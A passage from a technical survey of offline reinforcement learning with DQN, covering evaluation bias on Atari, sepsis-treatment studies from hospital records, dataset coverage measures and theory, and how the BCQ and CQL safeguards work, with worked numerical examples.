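Research on Atari can avoid this difficulty because the game is available for testing. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) trained DQN and its variants on recorded games. They tested the agents in the real game at regular intervals during training and reported the best performance, averaged over five agents. They state that performance deteriorated after a certain number of updates and that they used online evaluation to decide when to stop. They add that truly offline learning would need an offline way to decide this.

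The published Atari scores for *d3rlpy* (Seno and Imai, 2021), a software library for offline reinforcement learning, come from the best policy found during training, while its scores for simulated robots come from the final policy. Each Atari run lasted 12.5 million updates, with an evaluation every 125,000 updates, for a total of 100 evaluations.

Choosing the best of many evaluations can inflate a score because it hides any later decline and favours lucky measurements. Even if a policy never changed, the highest of 100 independent, normally distributed measurements would exceed its true score by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Evaluating the chosen policy again on new games would remove the bias from lucky measurements, but the score would still benefit from knowing when to stop training.

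A high score of this kind shows that training on the fixed dataset produced a good policy at some point, but a developer without access to the game might not have been able to identify that policy. Gulcehre and colleagues used a stricter procedure for their main comparison, choosing the regulariser's settings on nine games and applying them unchanged to the other 37.

### Deep Q-learning from hospital records

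Medical treatment can't be replayed like a game, so Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure. They divided each record into four-hour windows and used 48 measurements from each window as the state. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), giving 25 possible actions. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller rewards and penalties for changes in the patient's condition.

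The network was a Double DQN with separate streams for the value of the state and the relative advantage of each action. After training, it recommended the action with the highest predicted value. To keep the values reasonable, the researchers penalised predictions beyond ±20 and clipped the target network's outputs to the same range. This limits divergence, but it also hides impossible values that would otherwise reveal a problem. Wrong predictions can still fall anywhere between −20 and 20, and the method treats rarely used doses the same as common ones.

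Raghu and colleagues first compared the policy's recommendations for held-out patients with the clinicians' decisions. For patients with mild or moderate organ failure, the policy recommended vasopressors sparingly, in line with the clinicians' use. For the sickest patients, its recommendations differed from the clinicians' decisions, probably because there were few data, and the researchers cautioned against relying on the model for these patients.

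The researchers then compared mortality with the difference between the recommended and actual doses. Among moderately ill patients, mortality was lowest when the doses matched. A doubly robust estimate put the policy's value above the clinicians', but the researchers warned that this estimate might be unreliable because it often depended only on the model's prediction. They did not report how often the policy recommended doses that similar patients rarely received. All the checks used historical records.

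Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined such checks with a simpler learning algorithm and 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so treatment had a low estimated value and the data contained no evidence about withholding it. If 60% of treated patients died, Raghu and colleagues' final rewards would give treatment an average value of −3. A predicted value of 0 for withholding treatment would then be enough for the policy to recommend it.

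Comparing doses with mortality did not detect bad policies. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar curves, with the lowest mortality where the recommended dose matched the dose given. For vasopressors, the curves of all three policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors' treatment.

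Importance sampling had too little usable data. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout, and their stays were much shorter than usual. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. One estimator gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone, because the patients who had received neither drug were less ill to begin with.

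The model-based estimates were too high. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and a discount factor of 0.95, the clinicians' policy was worth about 30. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was around 70, although saving every patient after a stay of average length would be worth only about 51.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting policies to treatments with enough data, staying close to clinical practice, checking how many patients an estimate actually uses, and asking clinicians to review the recommendations. These steps make it easier to notice when a policy depends on guesses, but they cannot show that a new treatment works.

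Estimates from records can sound like clinical results when other publications repeat them. The 2019 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* credits Raghu and colleagues with demonstrating that their policies could reduce hospital mortality by 1.8% to 3.6%, although that figure was estimated from records and not measured in a trial.

More recent medical papers pay closer attention to unsupported actions. *DeepEN* (2025), on feeding intensive-care patients, warns that poorly supported values can lead to unsafe recommendations. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) adds conservative Q-learning as a safeguard to much the same network that Raghu and colleagues used. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) points to another safeguard, batch-constrained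 Q-learning.

Evaluation is still difficult. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) scored its sepsis policies on simulated treatment, starting from the initial states of held-out patients. A simulator can give a result for any treatment, including one no clinician tried, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator's model of how patients respond.

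## When plain DQN succeeds offline

Plain DQN cannot distinguish supported actions from unsupported ones, but this matters less when the dataset leaves few actions unsupported. In published experiments, offline DQN has produced results ranging from exploding values to policies that outperform the agent that collected the data. The algorithm is nearly the same in all these experiments, so much of the difference probably comes from the data.

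### How to measure coverage

Coverage is how much of the relevant state-action space a dataset contains. Theorists measure it with a concentrability coefficient, the worst ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. For a single policy π, it is

C(π) = max d(s,a)/μ(s,a)

where d(s,a) is the share of its steps that π spends on the pair, μ(s,a) is the pair's share of the dataset, and the maximum runs over all pairs. If a policy spends 10% of its steps on a pair that makes up 1% of the records, the ratio for that pair is 10. If the policy ever visits a pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

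Under full coverage, the coefficient is bounded for every policy. Under partial coverage, it is bounded for a good policy but perhaps not for others. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the expert's data have a coefficient of 1 for the expert's own policy, the lowest possible value, and an infinite coefficient for any policy that departs from the expert's choices. DQN takes a maximum over all actions, including those the expert never chose, so good coverage of the expert's policy does not protect DQN.

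The coefficient depends on what policies would visit, which a dataset alone does not reveal. Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two simpler measures:

- **SACo** (state-action coverage) is the number of unique state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. The reference is everything an online DQN experienced during training.
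- **TQ** (trajectory quality) is the average return in the dataset, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found by online training scores 1.

The table shows results for both on five datasets from a simplified version of Breakout. Each dataset has two million transitions, and the best online policy earned 18.02 points.

| Dataset | Unique pairs | SACo | Average return | TQ |
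|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 16,218 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Mixed (80% random data, 20% expert data) | 18,351 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Noisy (expert with 20% random actions) | 38,326 | 0.61 | 4.91 | 0.25 |
| Expert | 5,809 | 0.09 | 13.59 | 0.75 |
| Replay (a DQN's whole training) | 62,737 | 1 | 9.53 | 0.52 |

The expert's two million records contain fewer than 6,000 different pairs. Random play produces more, but only a quarter as many as the replay data, probably because a random player soon loses the ball and rarely sees the later stages of a game.

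SACo gives a state-action pair seen once the same weight as one seen a thousand times, and it does not measure whether a good policy would ever visit the pair. It can also exceed 1, as in one grid task where random data contained 35% more unique pairs than the reference dataset.

### Learning from a DQN's whole training history

The best-known success of offline DQN comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who built the DQN Replay Dataset. They trained five online DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved every transition, about 50 million per agent. Each of the 300 datasets starts with nearly random play and ends with that of a fully trained agent. They then trained new agents on these datasets, using the games only to evaluate the agents and pick their best scores.

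In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the best policy that the online DQN found. The medians are over the 60 games.

| Offline agent | Median, same number of updates as online DQN | Games won against online DQN | Median, five times as many updates | Games won against online DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with the original optimiser, RMSProp | 74.4% | 10 | 83.4% | 17 |
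| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 104.6% | 39 | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% | 44 | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 103.7% | 35 | 123.8% | 49 |

Offline DQN with its original optimiser did worse than online DQN in 43 of the 60 games, even after five times as many updates. Replacing the optimiser raised its median score by 28.5 points, more than the further gain from switching to QR-DQN (7 points) or REM (11.9 points). Agarwal and colleagues had not expected such a large effect and said it needed further investigation.

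The figure of 111.9% compares an offline DQN trained with Adam to an online DQN trained with RMSProp, whose score defines 100%. The agents therefore differ in optimiser as well as data. Adam raised the scores of both the active and passive agents in the tandem experiments, so an online DQN with Adam might have scored higher here too. Still, plain DQN learned to play most of the 60 games well from a fixed dataset, although nothing in the algorithm kept its policy close to the data.

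### How QR-DQN and REM work

In these experiments, QR-DQN has 200 outputs per action, each estimating a different quantile of the return. For quantile τ, training multiplies the loss by τ when the prediction is below the target and by 1 − τ when it is above. With τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where about one target in ten is above it.

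Random ensemble mixture (REM) also has 200 outputs per action, but each one estimates the ordinary action value. For every training batch, the algorithm draws 200 random numbers between 0 and 1 and divides each by their sum to obtain weights αₖ. It then trains the weighted average

Q(s,a) = Σ αₖQₖ(s,a)

towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the target network computes the values at s′ with the same weights. With two outputs of 4 and 8 and draws of 0.2 and 0.6, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the average is 7. When it acts, the agent uses an unweighted average.

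Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the random weights make training more robust, much as randomly switching off some units during training helps other networks. An ensemble whose targets used a plain average reached only 112.1%, about the same as a single DQN with Adam. REM also did better with separate networks, whose estimates vary more, than with outputs that shared most of their layers.

In preliminary tests on five games, random mixtures did substantially better than targets based on the lowest estimate in the ensemble. Taking the lowest estimate is a common way to limit overestimation, so overestimation may not have been the main problem with such a large and varied dataset.

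### Smaller and weaker datasets

To test the effect of dataset size, Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN and REM on randomly selected whole episodes from five games, so the smaller datasets could still include every stage of the original agent's training. With 10% of the data, about five million transitions, both methods performed comparably to the fully trained online DQN in most of the games. With 1%, their performance dropped drastically, and the training loss diverged in some cases.

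A separate test used only the first 20 million frames of each agent's training. This also gives five million transitions, but all from early, weaker policies. In most games, QR-DQN and REM outperformed the best policy in this dataset. The data therefore did not need to include expert play, although they did need a range of behaviour.

Neither test included plain DQN. Its results on the full dataset do not show how much data it needs, and the 10% figure may not apply to it.

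Agarwal and colleagues also revisited the continuous-control experiment in which DDPG had failed to learn well from a noisy agent's final buffer. On three simulated robots, a newer algorithm, TD3, significantly outperformed both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data. TD3 limits overestimation by using the lower of two value estimates in its targets, but it does not check whether the dataset covers the actions it evaluates. The earlier failure on this type of dataset was therefore partly due to the choice of DDPG.

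### Learning from one partly trained player

In their 2019 Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues obtained the opposite result. They trained an online DQN for 10 million steps in each of nine games, froze it, and used it to collect 10 million new transitions. In 80% of episodes, it took a random action 20% of the time. In the rest, it almost always took its highest-rated action. They chose a single behaviour policy because real systems often use one policy for a fixed period.

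This noise puts every action into the dataset, but the actions that the policy does not prefer are rare. In a game with 18 actions, each one comes up on only about 1.1% of the steps in a noisy episode.

In experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, DQN, QR-DQN and REM all performed poorly. QR-DQN was clearly the best of the three, yet it generally scored below the noisy policy that had collected the data. They report learning curves averaged over three runs rather than final scores. They also found that drops in performance coincided with divergence in the value estimates.

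The data did contain enough information for good play. Discrete BCQ, which excludes actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes, outperformed every other method in all nine games. In most games, though, it only matched the noise-free behaviour policy, so it discovered little that the original player had not already learned.

### Why the two Atari results differ

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

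| | DQN Replay Dataset | 2019 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60 | 9 |
| Source of the data | Every policy from one DQN's training | One frozen, partly trained DQN with added noise |
| Transitions per dataset | 50 million | 10 million |
| Optimiser for offline DQN | RMSProp or Adam | Adam |
| Training updates | 12.5 million or 62.5 million | 10 million |
| Average uses of each transition | 8 or 40 | 32 |
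| Standard of comparison | Fully trained online DQN | Partly trained DQN, with and without noise |

The last row makes the failure in the benchmark more striking, since the offline agents fell short of a lower standard.

The optimiser cannot explain the gap, because DQN used Adam in the benchmark and still failed. Training length is also an unlikely explanation. On the replay data, DQN with Adam reached 104.6% with more updates than in the benchmark but fewer uses of each transition, about eight on average compared with 32. In the 10% test, QR-DQN and REM used each transition about 400 times and still did well, so heavy reuse does not necessarily ruin learning.

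In the benchmark, QR-DQN and REM succeeded with five million transitions from the replay data but failed with ten million from a single policy. Dataset size therefore does not explain their failure, though it may matter for plain DQN. The most likely explanation is that the replay data came from many policies. A DQN in training keeps changing which action it prefers, so its history contains different actions in similar situations, along with their consequences. Data from a frozen policy with random noise mostly contains brief departures from one way of playing. The forked tandem experiment supports this explanation, since a fixed buffer from many policies preserved performance better than an endless supply of games from one.

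This comparison still combines results from separate studies, which differ in games, network details and score reporting. Neither study varied the number of behaviour policies while keeping the dataset size and training procedure the same. The evidence for plain DQN is even weaker because there are no results for it on the smaller replay datasets.

### Five kinds of data in six environments

Schweighofer and colleagues controlled the source of the data more closely. They generated the five types of dataset described above in each of six small environments and repeated this five times, for 150 datasets. Within each environment, every dataset had the same number of transitions. They then trained nine algorithms on each dataset with five random seeds, for 6,750 runs.

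The table shows DQN's average scores, where 0 matches random play and 1 matches the best online policy. As in the Atari work, these are the best scores found by testing policies in the environment during training.

| Environment | Random | Mixed | Noisy | Expert | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| MountainCar | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LavaGap | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
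| Dynamic Obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Breakout (simplified) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Space Invaders (simplified) | 1.18 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.02 | 1.29 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

DQN's average score was highest on replay data and by far the lowest on expert data. Across all 150 datasets, its performance correlated positively with coverage (SACo) and weakly negatively with the quality of play (TQ), so good play in the dataset did not make up for poor coverage. QR-DQN also averaged only 0.26 on expert data, and REM did slightly worse, so the variants that excelled on Atari replay data did not compensate for missing actions here.

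By contrast, a program that copied the recorded actions averaged 0.72 on expert data. It scored 0.90 in Dynamic Obstacles, where DQN trained on the same data scored 0.12.

### Why expert data can be worse than mixed data

Expert data can contain few or no examples of mistakes, as in LavaGap. The agent must cross a grid through a gap in a strip of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode without a reward. One expert dataset has 100,000 transitions but only 114 unique state-action pairs, so each pair appears almost 900 times on average. The data cover the safe route many times but contain little or nothing about stepping into the lava, so DQN has to extrapolate to estimate the value of that step.

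The mixed dataset from the same run has 1,819 unique pairs. Its random episodes record what happens when an agent touches the lava, and its expert episodes record how to reach the goal. Through bootstrapping, DQN can combine the two, using the random episodes to lower the values of harmful actions and the expert episodes to raise the values along the route. A program that copies actions cannot combine them this way, and it scored 0.21 on the mixed data, compared with 1.06 for DQN.

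CartPole is the exception, with slightly better results on expert data than on mixed data. Its expert must keep pushing a cart left and right to balance a pole, so both available actions probably occur in similar states, even without random exploration.

Random actions do not always produce broad coverage. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, which requires repeating the same action many times in a row. A random policy rarely does this, so it stays near the starting point. In one run, its dataset contained 3,315 unique state-action pairs, compared with 13,740 in the replay data. DQN's average score on random data was 0.42 in MountainCar, but it was 1.00 in Dynamic Obstacles, where random play reaches far more of the relevant states.

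Even the highest SACo does not guarantee success. In Breakout, DQN scored 0.39 on the replay data, while BCQ scored 0.98 and behaviour value estimation, which removes the maximum from training, scored 0.85. The data were good enough for other methods to score well, so the maximum in DQN's targets probably caused much of the failure. In MountainCar, however, removing the maximum lowered the score on replay data from 0.86 to 0.15, probably because most of the recorded behaviour was poor.

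In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained an offline agent to assign factory jobs to machines. Agents trained on random schedules outperformed those trained on schedules from stronger methods, such as genetic algorithms. The dataset's coverage mattered more than the quality of its schedules.

Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this result to two features of the task. Every assignment receives a reward based on how much it lengthens the schedule, and every episode has the same number of steps, so random play cannot end early. The result is evidence that coverage matters, but it does not test plain DQN because their algorithm penalises high values for unrecorded actions.

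### Adding the missing actions

Datasets collected by different policies differ in more than coverage. Santos and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of coverage. They generated datasets from policies that followed the optimal action values but took a random action with probability ε. They trained DQN on two versions of each dataset, one as collected and one in which every state-action pair appeared at least once. The six environments were two grids, a task with several parallel paths, and three standard control problems.

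Without the added pairs, DQN performed poorly when ε was low, even though nearly all the recorded behaviour was optimal. Its performance improved as ε rose, then fell in some environments when the policy became too random to reach the rewards often. Adding the pairs substantially improved performance in all six environments.

The intervention can be very small. One of the grids has 64 squares and five actions, or 320 state-action pairs, and its dataset holds 50,000 transitions. One record of each pair would take up 0.64% of the dataset, and is usually enough because the outcomes are almost deterministic.

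Without such records, DQN's value estimates can be far from the true values. The reward in this grid is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so no true value can exceed 10. DQN's average value error was about 245,000 on the worst type of dataset, compared with 0.05 on data that covered all state-action pairs evenly.

However, DQN did not need full coverage. In the grid, a dataset with 87% of the pairs was enough for the maximum score. In the mountain car task, 68% coverage gave a score of 0.97, slightly above the 0.94 from complete and even coverage. Pairs far from any good route have little effect on the values along such a route.

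Even when the dataset included every state-action pair, DQN did worse as the data's distribution moved further from that of an optimal policy. Santos and colleagues suggest that when some records are rare, values can't spread through the network's estimates.

The grid's settings make this plausible. Training used batches of 100 transitions and copied the target network every 1,000 updates, so a pair with one record among 50,000 would appear only about twice between copies, while updates on all the other records also change the shared weights. The shortest route to the goal takes 14 moves, and if each has only one record, the reward's value has to propagate back through all 14.

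Santos and colleagues ran the same tests with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a safeguarded method that lowers the values of poorly represented actions. CQL did better than DQN on the datasets as collected, especially those close to optimal play. DQN did better when the data included every state-action pair, particularly on data far from an optimal policy, because CQL failed to use valuable actions that appeared only rarely. A safeguard can therefore be a disadvantage when the data already cover the alternatives.

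### What theory guarantees with full coverage

A bounded concentrability coefficient limits how much worse a model's errors can be under a new policy than they are on the data. Let e(s,a) be the error in fitting a Bellman target. Since d(s,a) is never more than C times μ(s,a),

Σ d(s,a)e(s,a)² ≤ C Σ μ(s,a)e(s,a)²

If C = 10 and the mean squared error on the dataset is 0.01, the mean squared error on the pairs that the policy visits is at most 0.1. Without a bound on C, even a perfect fit to the data does not limit the errors elsewhere.

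As Santos and colleagues explain, theorists use this idea to bound the difference between the optimal values and those of the learned policy. The bounds generally have the form

value loss ≤ C × approximation error + sampling error

Approximation error depends on how well the model can represent the values it has to learn. Sampling error shrinks with more data and more rounds of training. Bounded concentrability therefore makes a good result possible, but the result still requires a suitable model and a large dataset.

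In these bounds, C accounts for any sequence of policies, so even if a developer cares only about the states on an optimal route, C depends on every state that some policy could reach from there, with less weight on states more steps away. This is consistent with DQN's failure on expert data, which contain little beyond the expert's own route.

Santos and colleagues also proved that if nothing is known about which pairs matter, the safest dataset contains every pair equally often. In the worst case, the policy spends all its time on the pair with the smallest share of the data, and C is 1 divided by that share. Equal shares minimise this worst-case value, which is 320 in the grid with 320 pairs. Atari has so many possible screens that the same calculation gives a useless bound, and success there must depend on how well the network generalises between similar screens.

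Santos and colleagues cite a proof by Wang, Foster and Kakade that a dataset can cover a linear model's features well and still not be enough to evaluate a policy efficiently.

### What partial coverage leaves unsolved

Full coverage is rarely realistic, but covering only the optimal policy is not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved this in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, even under two further conditions that seem generous. The first is that the learner's set of candidate value functions includes the true Q∗. The second, Bellman completeness, is that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate gives a function that is also in the set.

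In the example, the learner has only four candidate functions, and the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy is at most 2. The task begins with a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, and the other with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is small. Each action leads through a large group of intermediate states to its own final state.

In the final state reached by the better action, a recorded action gives a reward of 1. In the one reached by the worse action, the recorded action gives 0. One of the unrecorded actions there gives 1, but the learner does not know which, and a wrong guess can lose 2 points. The two routes differ by only Δ under Q∗, because Q∗ measures the value of each route when the agent chooses correctly at the end. A learner that must avoid unrecorded actions loses 1 point by taking the worse route.

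To find the better route, the learner can compare the initial rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Or it can try to link separate transitions by finding two that share an intermediate state, which takes on the order of √|S| samples, where |S| is the number of states. With Δ = 0.001 and a million states, these figures are about a million and a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Both sample counts can grow without limit while the data still cover the optimal policy well. Recording whole episodes does not remove the problem in long tasks.

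This lower bound applies to every algorithm, so no safeguard can overcome it without an additional assumption. But it is a worst-case bound, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

Liu and colleagues also identify assumptions that make learning possible, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions in every state, or an objective that penalises departures from a reference policy. With the penalised objective and a suitable set of candidate functions, the bound on the loss is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of transitions and C is the coefficient of the optimal policy, so four times as much data halves the bound.

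These positive results apply to methods that account for uncertainty about the values, including a version of CQL. The guarantees do not extend to plain DQN, which does not account for that uncertainty.

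## What safeguards add to DQN in training and in action choice

Plain DQN takes the maximum predicted value over all actions, including those that are rare or absent in the dataset, both in its training targets and when it chooses an action. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes rarely recorded actions before taking the maximum. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action in the maximum but trains the network to give lower values to actions with little support in the dataset.

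### BCQ filters the actions

Fujimoto and colleagues first designed BCQ for continuous control. That version learns to generate actions like the recorded ones, slightly adjusts a handful of them and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The version in their Atari benchmark is much simpler because, with discrete actions, a network can output the probability of every action. It adds a behaviour model G(a|s), which estimates how likely the recorded agent was to take action a in state s. The model shares the Q-network's convolutional layers and learns to predict the recorded action by ordinary classification.

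An action passes the filter if

G(a|s) / max G(b|s) > τ

where the maximum runs over all actions b in the same state, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The Atari experiments used τ = 0.3. Suppose a state has four actions with these estimates:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Divided by the largest | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
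| Predicted value | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Passes at τ = 0.3 | yes | yes | no | no |

In this state, DQN takes the fourth action and BCQ takes the second. If the state is instead the next state s′ of a recorded transition with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99, DQN's target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91 and BCQ's is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Discrete BCQ also selects and evaluates the next action with separate networks, as Double DQN does, but this example assumes both networks have the same values.

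The threshold τ sets how far BCQ can depart from the recorded actions. At τ = 0.1, the third action also passes, and the target rises to 6.94. At τ = 0, every action passes, and BCQ becomes Q-learning. When τ is close to 1, only the most common recorded action passes, so the agent imitates it.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, when values are stored in a table, a strict version of the filter that allows only recorded state-action pairs finds the best policy that never leaves the data. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof requires a deterministic environment and what they call a coherent dataset, in which every next state also appears as the starting state of a record unless it ends the episode.

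Experiments with networks support the idea. BCQ's value estimates stayed stable in the Atari benchmark, where DQN's diverged. They also stayed stable on the Hopper robot, where Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ with DDPG and with a DQN that chose each joint's setting from a discrete set. In another test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ strongly outperformed this expert, while DDPG, DQN and copying the expert's actions all did poorly.

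### CQL lowers the values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the maximum alone and changed the loss. For each recorded pair (s,a), CQL adds the penalty

α [ log Σ exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ]

to the usual training error. The sum runs over all actions b, and α sets the strength. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. For the values 4, 5, 6 and 9 it is 9.07, so a record of the second action incurs a penalty of 4.07α.

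The first term of the penalty's gradient lowers each action's value in proportion to exp Q(s,b), so most of the reduction falls on the highest prediction. The second term raises the recorded action's value. The table gives the average effect when the records contain the four actions in the proportions above.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the downward push | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 93.0% |
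| Share of the upward push | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Net effect, in units of α | +0.594 | +0.283 | +0.034 | −0.910 |

The penalty does not need a behaviour model, because it takes the action frequencies directly from the records. It also has little effect on the value of a well-supported action. If an action has the highest value and makes up 93% of the records, the penalty's upward and downward pushes on that value cancel.

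The ordinary training error counteracts this by drawing each recorded value towards its target. Suppose that a table stores the values, the error term is half the squared error, and the four actions have true values of 4, 5, 6 and 9. With α = 1, the stored values settle at 4.5, 4.8, 4.3 and 3.7, so the agent takes the second action, as it would with BCQ, and gets 4 points less than the best action would give. With α = 0.1, they settle at 4.1, 5.1, 5.8 and 6.4, so the agent takes the fourth.

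### Why CQL needs no filter when it acts

CQL's agent still takes the action with the highest predicted value, and its training targets still include every action. CQL protects both steps by changing the predicted values they share. Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α widens the gap between the average value of recorded actions and that of the penalized actions. A poorly supported action then needs a larger overestimate to have the highest predicted value.

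They also proved that the predicted value of the policy, averaged over its actions, is at most its true value, though predictions for individual actions can still be too high. In the example with α = 1, the first action's predicted value rises from 4 to 4.5 because the recorded agent took it often. But for a policy that picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q, the average prediction is 4.45, below the true average of 5.44.

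In experiments on a dataset for the Hopper robot, CQL's estimate of its policy's value was 43 points too low. Taking the lowest prediction of two networks gave an estimate 3.7 million too high, and even with 20 networks the estimate was about 24,000 too high.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Every action has some probability of appearing in every recorded state. If the fourth action never appeared, no record would hold its value up. With α = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and the other values fixed, a table entry would fall from 9 to below 6 in about 44 updates and then keep falling ever more slowly.
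- The penalty is strong enough to outweigh errors from small samples. The necessary α shrinks as the number of records grows.
- The policy changes slowly between updates. A greedy policy can switch actions abruptly, as policy churn in Double DQN showed.
- The model of the values is a table, a linear function or a network in an idealised, very wide form. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

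Both safeguards also depend on having records at the next state. In the earlier feedback loop, where w grew without limit, the log stopped at s′, where only one action was available. BCQ's filter would pass that action because it is automatically the most probable one, and CQL would have no record at s′ on which to apply its penalty. The loop would therefore diverge under either method. A developer can avoid this case by discarding transitions whose next state has no record.

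### Results on Atari and at larger scale

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on parts of the DQN Replay Dataset. They added CQL's penalty to QR-DQN and kept its other settings, so comparing the two methods isolates the penalty's effect fairly well, though it doesn't show what the penalty would add to plain DQN. The table shows average returns for random samples of the data.

| Game | QR-DQN, 1% of data | REM, 1% | CQL, 1% | QR-DQN, 10% of data | REM, 10% | CQL, 10% |
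|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | −6.9 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 7.9 | 11.0 | 61.1 | 151 | 86.7 | 269 |
| Q*bert | 384 | 343 | 14,012 | 7,091 | 8,624 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 500 | 779 | 2,985 | 3,937 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 166 | 387 | 592 | 189 | 75.1 | 156 |

With 1% of the data, CQL did best in all five games, and in Q*bert it scored 36 times as high as QR-DQN. With 10%, it did best in three. The penalty thus helped most where gaps in the data were largest. These scores come from agents trained for five times the standard number of updates, which puts methods that decline late in training at a disadvantage. In Asterix, CQL scored much lower with 10% of the data than with 1%, but the researchers had also lowered the penalty weight α from 4 to 1, so the cause is unclear.

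When the data came from only the first 20% of the original agent's training, CQL generally matched or beat QR-DQN and REM, but its advantage was smaller.

Later work applied the same approach to larger networks. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained a single network to play 40 Atari games from sub-optimal data. The network scored about 2.5 times as high as the previous best method, a transformer trained on the same kind of records, and exceeded human performance in 40% of the games. *Stop Regressing* (2024) replaced the usual value loss with a classification loss and got still better results as the networks grew, this time on near-optimal data from 40 games. Neither result isolates the safeguard's effect, because the network and the loss also changed, but both show that offline Q-learning can benefit from scale.

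### Filter and penalty compared

| | Discrete BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Leave out actions that the behaviour model rates as rare | Include every action, after the penalty has lowered some values |
| Action choice | Applies the same filter | Takes the ordinary maximum |
| Extra model | Behaviour model | None |
| Main setting | Threshold τ | Penalty strength α |
| Typical failure | A wrong probability admits a bad action or removes a good one | A weak penalty leaves overestimates; a strong one hides good but rare actions |

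Once its behaviour model is accurate, BCQ excludes rare actions no matter how high their values are. CQL's protection builds up gradually, so early targets can still contain wrong guesses, but CQL can choose a rare action when the evidence for it is strong. In the example with α = 0.1, CQL chose the fourth action, which BCQ at τ = 0.3 would exclude even if its value were 900.

BCQ depends heavily on its behaviour model. If the model gave the fourth action a probability of 0.20 and the first 0.42, the ratio would be 0.48, and BCQ would use the dubious value of 9 in both the training target and the choice of action. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods of this kind can fail dramatically when the behaviour model is wrong, for instance when it assumes one typical action but the data contain several. A discrete model can represent several typical actions, but it can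 still confuse states that look alike.

The filter also compares actions only within the same state. In a state unlike any in the dataset, the model might give all four actions a probability of 0.25, and all four would pass. The original BCQ partly addressed this by using two value networks and giving more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The discrete version uses Double DQN instead, so it lacks this penalty.

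A penalty can also influence earlier decisions. Levine and colleagues point out that when a method includes the penalty for departing from the behaviour policy in its values, the policy also learns to avoid actions that lead to larger departures later. CQL has a similar effect because its lowered values at s′ enter the targets for the state-action pairs that lead to s′.

The filter is harder to apply when actions can be combined in many ways. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) splits each action into components and trains a separate behaviour model for each. With five components of five levels each, the models estimate 25 probabilities instead of 3,125. But separate filters would let through a combination that never appears in the records if the levels of two components are each common on their own.

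### What a filter in only one stage would do

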